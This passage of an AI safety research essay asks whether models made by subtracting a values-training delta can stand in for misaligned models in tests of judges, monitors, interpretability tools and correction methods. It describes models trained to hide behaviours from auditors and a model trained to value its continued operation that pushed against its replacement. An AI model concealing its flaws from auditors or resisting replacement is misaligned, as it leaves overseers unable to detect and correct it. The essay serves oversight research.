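An edit can remain in the weights after its effect on behaviour has gone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering directions into the weights of five models and then trained the models further. Ordinary supervised training largely reversed one of the behavioural effects, while a reinforcement-learning setup left it almost intact. The weight edit hardly changed in either case, so supervised training must have counteracted it without removing it. A negated model could likewise return to good behaviour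 with −λτ still almost entirely in its weights, and checking the weights alone would not reveal the change in behaviour.

### How much is known about negated models

Negated models have had little testing on these criteria, and most of it came from subtracting bad traits instead of good values:

| Criterion | Evidence from negated models |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Inconsistent after subtracting a safety delta; a clear shift to avoiding questions after subtracting expertise |
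| Knowledge | Some MMLU scores after subtracting bad traits; none found for good values |
| Chat quality | Human ratings after subtracting toxicity; none found for good values |
| Natural reasoning text | None found |
| Natural activations | None found |
| Consistent preferences | None found |
| Persistence | One robot skill, which came back quickly with retraining; none found for language models |

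The next table compares the methods themselves. The figures come from different models and judges, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Data needed | Control over strength | Specificity | Coherence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful answers | Good, by blending | Misbehaviour spreads beyond the training topic | 99% of answers in the best organisms | Varies with later training |
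| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Good, by blending | Keeps most knowledge of its field | Close to the starting model in chat quality | None found |
| Prompting | One instruction | Only by rewording | Quirks leak into up to 12.5% of unrelated answers | About 88 out of 100 | Ends with the prompt |
| Activation steering | About 200 examples | One number, with a narrow range | Answers drift away from the question | About 49 out of 100 on average, higher with newer methods | Ends with the steering, unless written into the weights |
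| Negating a values delta | Good answers only | One number, but no reliable range found | Likely to change style and refusals too | None found for an opposite character | None found |

Negation's one clear advantage is that it needs no harmful data, but prompting doesn't need any either. For a model organism whose flaw is in its weights, preference training followed by blending currently looks like the best choice. Like negation, it lets researchers set the flaw's strength with a single number, and it also lets them confirm that the flaw exists before they reduce it.

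Negation could still help find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to put in a dataset. To compete with other deliberately misaligned models, a negated model would need to give misaligned answers to roughly 40% of Turner and colleagues' questions and coherent answers to 99% of them. Its knowledge and chat quality would also have to stay close to the starting model's, because a model that gives bad medical advice after losing its medical knowledge would meet the first two requirements.

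## Can negated models stand in for misaligned ones in tests of oversight and correction?

Even a negated model that met this standard would be useful only if results from testing it also held for models that become misaligned in ordinary training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) defines when such a substitution is sound. It considers the effect of a treatment a on an outcome y under a training recipe ψ. Writing E for that effect, a proxy treatment a′ is valid if

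E(a, y; ψ) = E(a′, y; ψ)

Here a would be misalignment that arises in training, a′ would be the subtraction of a values delta, and y might be how often a monitor raises an alarm. Because the definition includes the outcome, a negated model can be a valid stand-in in one test but not in another. Many tests also don't require the outcomes to be exactly equal. For example, to choose between two monitors, researchers only need to know that the one that does better on negated models also does better on naturally misaligned ones.

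A negated model can stand in for a misaligned one in tests of a judge that reads only a model's answers if the two models give similar answers. Tests of interpretability tools, which examine activations or weights, also require the misbehaviour to have similar internal causes in both models. Tests of correction require the two models to change in similar ways when researchers train them further.

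### Judges that read only text

A text-only judge would flag two models equally often if they gave the same answers with the same probabilities, but matching their overall misalignment rates isn't enough. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant misbehaviour and 40% of subtle misbehaviour. It will catch 84% of a negated model's bad answers if 80% of them are blatant, but only 51% of a naturally misaligned model's bad answers if 20% of them are blatant. Researchers can account for this difference by reporting a catch rate for each kind of misbehaviour, as long as the negated model produces enough of each.

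Some monitors also read a model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had an auditing model question their medical model organisms. Without interpretability tools, the auditor did much better on organisms whose reasoning openly mentioned the planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). Nobody knows whether a negated model would state its motives in its reasoning.

Models may also hide their behaviour from auditors who question them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. After the first stage of training, the models often confessed when asked, which the researchers thought was unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent then found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool.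 That tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

A negated model would probably need separate training in concealment. Subtracting the weight changes from honesty training might make it more likely to lie about itself, but it could hide a flaw only if it had information about that flaw. Training it to hide the flaw would require examples of concealment, which would partly undo negation's main advantage of needing no harmful data.

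### Why matching behaviour is not enough for interpretability

The clearest evidence comes from the 61 model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues matched for behaviour. Their quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, nearly all the variants showed it at rates within six percentage points of a reference variant. Yet how easily four interpretability tools exposed the quirks still depended heavily on the training method. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

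The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. The most consistent result was that the most realistic method produced model organisms that were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. In this method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training and repeated that stage, rather than adding the quirk to a finished model.

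Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the organisms' answers, each with a different architecture from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on students, compared with 41.1% on directly trained organisms. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the organism. The students were trained only on their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

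Submarine organisms trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than those trained on existing data, though they showed the quirk equally often. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference. All the models had about one billion weights, so the results might not hold for larger models with dangerous traits.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason why model organisms can be unrealistically easy to read. They ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they averaged the difference in activations and translated that average into the words it made more likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were related to the fine-tuning.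 For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments".

An auditing agent with these readouts and five prompts identified the training's broad aim for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the readouts reached 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so the researchers warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic examples of broader training.

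The researchers suspect overfitting, because every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, and a model can reduce its training loss by weakly representing that subject on every input. When they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the corresponding part from the original model, the model organisms became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting general text.

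Mixing in an equal amount of general text removed enough of the trace to defeat the auditing agents, although it sometimes weakened the planted belief. Mixing may not always work, however. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of organisms, and found that mixing in unrelated data made the organism harder to read in two pairs, easier in two, and about the same in four. Narrow training also doesn't always leave a trace, as Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost none even without added chat data.

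No published study seems to have run these tests on a negated model. Based on the Taylor expansion, subtracting λτ should change the activations by about −λ times as much as the values training did, for small weight changes. If the values data was narrow, the negated model should contain a readable trace of it with the sign reversed, and an auditor could flip the sign to identify the subject of the training. That would reveal how researchers built the negated model, but it wouldn't show that the tool could find misalignment with some other cause. Broad values data would probably leave a fainter trace.

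The weights offer an even easier shortcut. For any model θ with the same architecture, a detector could calculate

score = −(θ − θ₀)·τ / ‖τ‖²

For a negated model, this score is exactly λ. A detector developed only on models negated with one delta could learn to use the score to separate them perfectly from the starting model. Ilharco and colleagues found that the weight changes for most pairs of different tasks are nearly perpendicular. If a naturally misaligned model's weight changes were also nearly perpendicular to τ, that model would score about zero. A fair test would therefore need deltas from several datasets and training seeds, as well as misaligned models made by other methods.

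### Extrapolation as an auditing tool

Extrapolation can help an audit even when the extrapolated model is not a good stand-in for anything. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, describes a way to look for rare bad behaviour that a training run has introduced. The method runs the models from before and after training side by side and combines their logits, the scores they give to each possible next token:

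amplified = after + α(after − before)

The method uses the amplified scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and repeats. With α above zero, it extrapolates beyond the trained model, as ExPO does, but in the scores instead of the weights. It multiplies each token's probability after training by (p_after/p_before)^α, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If training made a token 100 times more likely, α = 0.3 multiplies its probability by about 4 before rescaling. These factors can compound over a whole answer.

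| What the training contained | α | Bad answers, ordinary sampling | Bad answers, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| The first 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden phrase that triggers an insult | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The second case is the most interesting because, by the end of the run, the model gave harmful answers to the test prompt 1 time in 100 without amplification. The method had given early warning of a real change, although several of the amplified answers Goodfire prints are muddled. The first two cases used models with one billion weights, and their results in the table come from one prompt each.

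Goodfire stresses that amplification finds behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are, since it deliberately exaggerates them. Auditors then have to check whether the trained model itself ever behaves that way. An amplified model has a much easier standard to meet than a model organism, because it only has to give auditors behaviours to look for.

Researchers could try the same thing in reverse, using before − λ(after − before) to find answers that values training had suppressed. Goodfire's three cases don't include this. The combined scores would change exactly linearly with λ at each step, which avoids the nonlinear effects of changing weights, but gibberish could still become more likely than lies as λ grew. The method also wouldn't produce a new set of weights, so researchers couldn't use the result to test interpretability or retraining.

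### Adding the delta back restores the starting model

Tests of correction have a more basic problem. Whatever subtraction did to the model, one addition undoes it:

(θ₀ − λτ) + λτ = θ₀

Undoing the subtraction in a negated model loses nothing useful, because the model learned nothing from it. A model that became misaligned over a long training run has no equivalent fix. Its developers may have kept an earlier checkpoint that behaved well, but going back to it would lose everything useful the model had learned since. Undoing the subtraction also repairs any damage it did to the model's abilities, so a correction method could seem to improve those abilities when it was only reversing the edit.

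Other model organisms have exact inverses too, since unmerging a LoRA adapter restores the starting model. But researchers usually correct a misaligned model by training it on examples of good conduct, which is also how they would have made τ. The most obvious repair for a negated model therefore moves its weights straight back along the direction they subtracted.

The earlier approximation for the fine-tuning loss, loss(s) ≈ loss(0) − ks + ½ks², gives an estimate of how strong this pull could be. Its slope at s = −λ is −k(1 + λ), so at λ = 2 the loss on the values data falls three times as steeply towards the starting model as it did when the original fine-tuning began. If the approximation held exactly, plain gradient descent on the same data would follow the original training path, enlarged by a factor of 1 + λ. It would take the same number of steps to close a given fraction of the gap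 to the fine-tuned model, whatever the value of λ.

In practice the approximation breaks down as λ grows. The robot experiment still suggests the same conclusion, because retraining quickly restored the drawer skill that subtraction had suppressed.

Researchers can measure how far a repair relies on this shortcut. If Δ is the weight change that the repair makes, the share of the subtraction that it reverses is

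(Δ·τ) / (λ‖τ‖²)

They can then remove the part of Δ that lies along τ and test what remains. In the three-weight model from the start, the weights at λ = 1 were (1.6, −1.3, 0.5), the refusal score was −1.0, and the delta was (0.4, 0.3, 0). Suppose a repair adds (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which reverses 84% of the subtraction and raises the score to −0.1. Without the part along τ, the repair is (−0.036, 0.048, 0.1) and the score is −0.94, so nearly all of the improvement came from undoing the edit. If a repair still worked without that part, there would be more reason to expect it to work on other models.

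A stricter precaution would be to distil the negated model into a student with a different architecture, as Szablewski and colleagues did with their organisms. The student's weights would not lie on the original line, so adding τ back would be impossible. However, distillation would require generating misaligned answers to train on, and the student would learn only the behaviour that appeared in them.

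Models that became misaligned through training don't always recover so neatly. Nadaf's attempts to edit a trained persona out of the weights failed, for example. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 0 to 40.7. The researchers then steered it along an honesty direction taken from the aligned model:

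| Model | Misaligned rate | Average alignment score | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After risky financial training | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, first method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered towards honesty, second method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had originally been, but only about halved its misalignment. So the risky advice had done more than make the model less honest. The same kind of repair would look much more complete on a model made by subtracting an honesty delta.

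### How misaligned models respond to retraining

How a model became misaligned affects which repairs work. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make four chat models answer harmful requests using six fine-tuning methods, then tried to make two of them safe again using the same methods. DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama 3.1, but it also reduced general ability, and it was not the best method for models that had become unsafe through LoRA or its compressed version, QLoRA. Gemma 2 had resisted five of the six attempts to make it unsafe. Retraining those Gemma models to be safe did little good, and some methods made them less safe.

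Training history mattered too. Zhang and colleagues put one Llama model through five rounds of unsafe and safe training, and both kinds of training gradually became less effective. These models are mostly examples of lost refusals rather than bad values, but the results give little reason to assume that a repair that works on a negated model will work on one with a different training history.

The best current standard for testing corrections comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They ask whether a method stops the behaviour, whether the behaviour stays away after further training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. One of their organisms cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The other gives harmful answers to all kinds of questions after training on insecure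 code. These are results for the cheating organism in two models. The cheating rate is the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but wrong, in the way the hint suggested, with it:

| Correction method | Cheating rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating rate, Qwen3-4B | Hinted questions answered correctly, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.1% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
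| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some practice answers partway through one of the organism's bad answers, so that the model learns to recover. Both PEARL and supervised fine-tuning reduced cheating to below the original models' rates. Exactly reversing the organism's training would only have restored those rates, so reversal isn't the best possible correction. Gradient ascent seemed to stop Qwen from cheating, but the model could then answer almost none of the hinted questions.

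Which method lasted longest depended on the type of flaw. PEARL held up much better than the other methods when the researchers retrained the broadly misaligned organism on the data that had originally misaligned it. For the cheating Qwen organism, supervised fine-tuning lasted longer under heavy retraining on the original data. A negated model has no harmful training data to reuse in such a test, so researchers would have to choose some, and the result might depend on their choice.

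Negated models might still help researchers test how much good behaviour each correction method needs to get started, if λ controls how often the models still behave well. Reinforcement learning works poorly when a model almost never gives a good answer to reward. He and colleagues give this as a reason to begin with a short period of supervised fine-tuning, which cut the cheating rate of reinforcement learning in Qwen from 74.8% to 1.3%.

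### Do models spring back?

Correction might also look easy because the starting model's behaviour is more stable than anything fine-tuning adds. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat language models as text compressors and predict that further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare datasets to springs, with larger datasets being stiffer. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should change about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

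To test this, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). This isn't conclusive, since the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been more predictable. In a second experiment, models trained on more safe answers became unsafe faster when later trained on unsafe ones. The effect increased with model size, up to seven billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining.

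If bad behaviour reverts in the way Ji and colleagues' theory describes, a model organism trained on a few thousand harmful examples should be easier to correct than a model that learned to misbehave throughout a long training run. A negated model could be easier still, because it was never trained on examples of misbehaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, argues that models revert mainly in response to training examples they predict badly. A negated model should predict examples of good conduct especially badly, so training on them should make it revert strongly. However, none of this work tested negated models, and the theory describes a return towards pretraining, which may not restore a chat model's good values.

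Emergently misaligned models sometimes recover quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, even when they were about another subject. The paper cautions that this may not apply to other kinds of misalignment.

Some quick recoveries from misalignment are partly an artifact of response length in the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when they resumed training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

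The same illusion could easily arise with a negated model. If the values delta had made answers longer and gentler, subtracting it would make them shorter and blunter, and retraining might restore the style before the values. Any study of correction would need repair data that matches the negated model's answers in length and tone.

### What negated models could be good for

The case for negated models is strongest when researchers know too little about natural ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses model organisms because researchers often can't establish whether a naturally occurring model is misaligned or control for other differences between models. With negation, they know what edit was made, can compare the result with the starting model, and can adjust the severity of the misalignment.

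Negated models would be well suited to calibrating a judge. Researchers could ask the starting model and several negated versions the same questions, have people label a sample of the answers, and compare the judge's alarms with the human labels as λ rises. Using the same questions removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. The starting model would show how often the judge raises false alarms, and a random edit of the same size would show whether the judge mistakes a damaged model for a misaligned one.

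Negated models could also be used to screen new oversight methods with little effort. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of proposed methods would work on naturally misaligned models, that 90% of those would also pass a test on negated models, and that 60% of the methods that don't work would pass too. A method that passed would have a 27% chance of working, only slightly above the original 20%, while one that failed would have a 6% chance. In this example, the test would be a reasonable way to discard methods, but passing it would be too little evidence to approve one.

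All this assumes that subtraction can produce coherent misbehaviour. Even if it can, the resulting model would lack the features that make natural misalignment most worrying. Values training usually consists of separate examples of good answers, and subtracting its effects doesn't give a model a long-term goal. It also doesn't teach the model to recognise a test, behave well until the test is over, or protect its aims from retraining.

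Researchers can train some of these features in directly. de la Fuente and Conmy taught a Qwen model with four billion weights to value its own continued operation. In one test, the model acted as a university help desk during a move to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available and cited the risks of the move. This was far from strategic resistance, since the model argued openly and neither refused nor deceived anyone, but it was closer than anything negation has produced.

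Size is another limitation. Researchers have mostly negated language models with eight billion weights or fewer, which may be too small to keep up a deception that a much larger model could manage. Ji and colleagues found that larger models revert faster, so results about correction may not carry over to larger models either.

The ratings below assume a negated model that is coherent and has passed the control tasks:

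| Research use | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a judge that reads only text | Suitable | The judge sees only the answers, and λ gives graded severity, but researchers should report each kind of misbehaviour separately |
| Checking whether a monitor mistakes damage for malice | Suitable | The starting model and random edits of the same size provide matched comparisons |
| Screening new oversight methods | Suitable for rejecting them | Failure is informative, but success says little about natural cases |
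| Auditing a model by questioning it | Doubtful | Subtraction doesn't teach concealment, so researchers would have to add it |
| Comparing interpretability tools | Doubtful | How easily tools find a flaw depends on how researchers made the organism, and the change lies along one direction |
| Comparing correction methods | Doubtful | A repair may only undo the subtraction, so researchers should test it with that part removed or on a distilled copy |
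| Predicting how well a correction will work on naturally misaligned models | Unsuitable | Natural cases have no known delta that restores good behaviour without losing useful training |
| Testing defences against strategic deception or resistance to retraining | Unsuitable | Nothing in the subtraction supplies a long-term goal, awareness of tests or a motive to resist |
| Estimating how often misalignment arises | Unsuitable | Researchers create the flaw on purpose, by a route that ordinary training doesn't follow |
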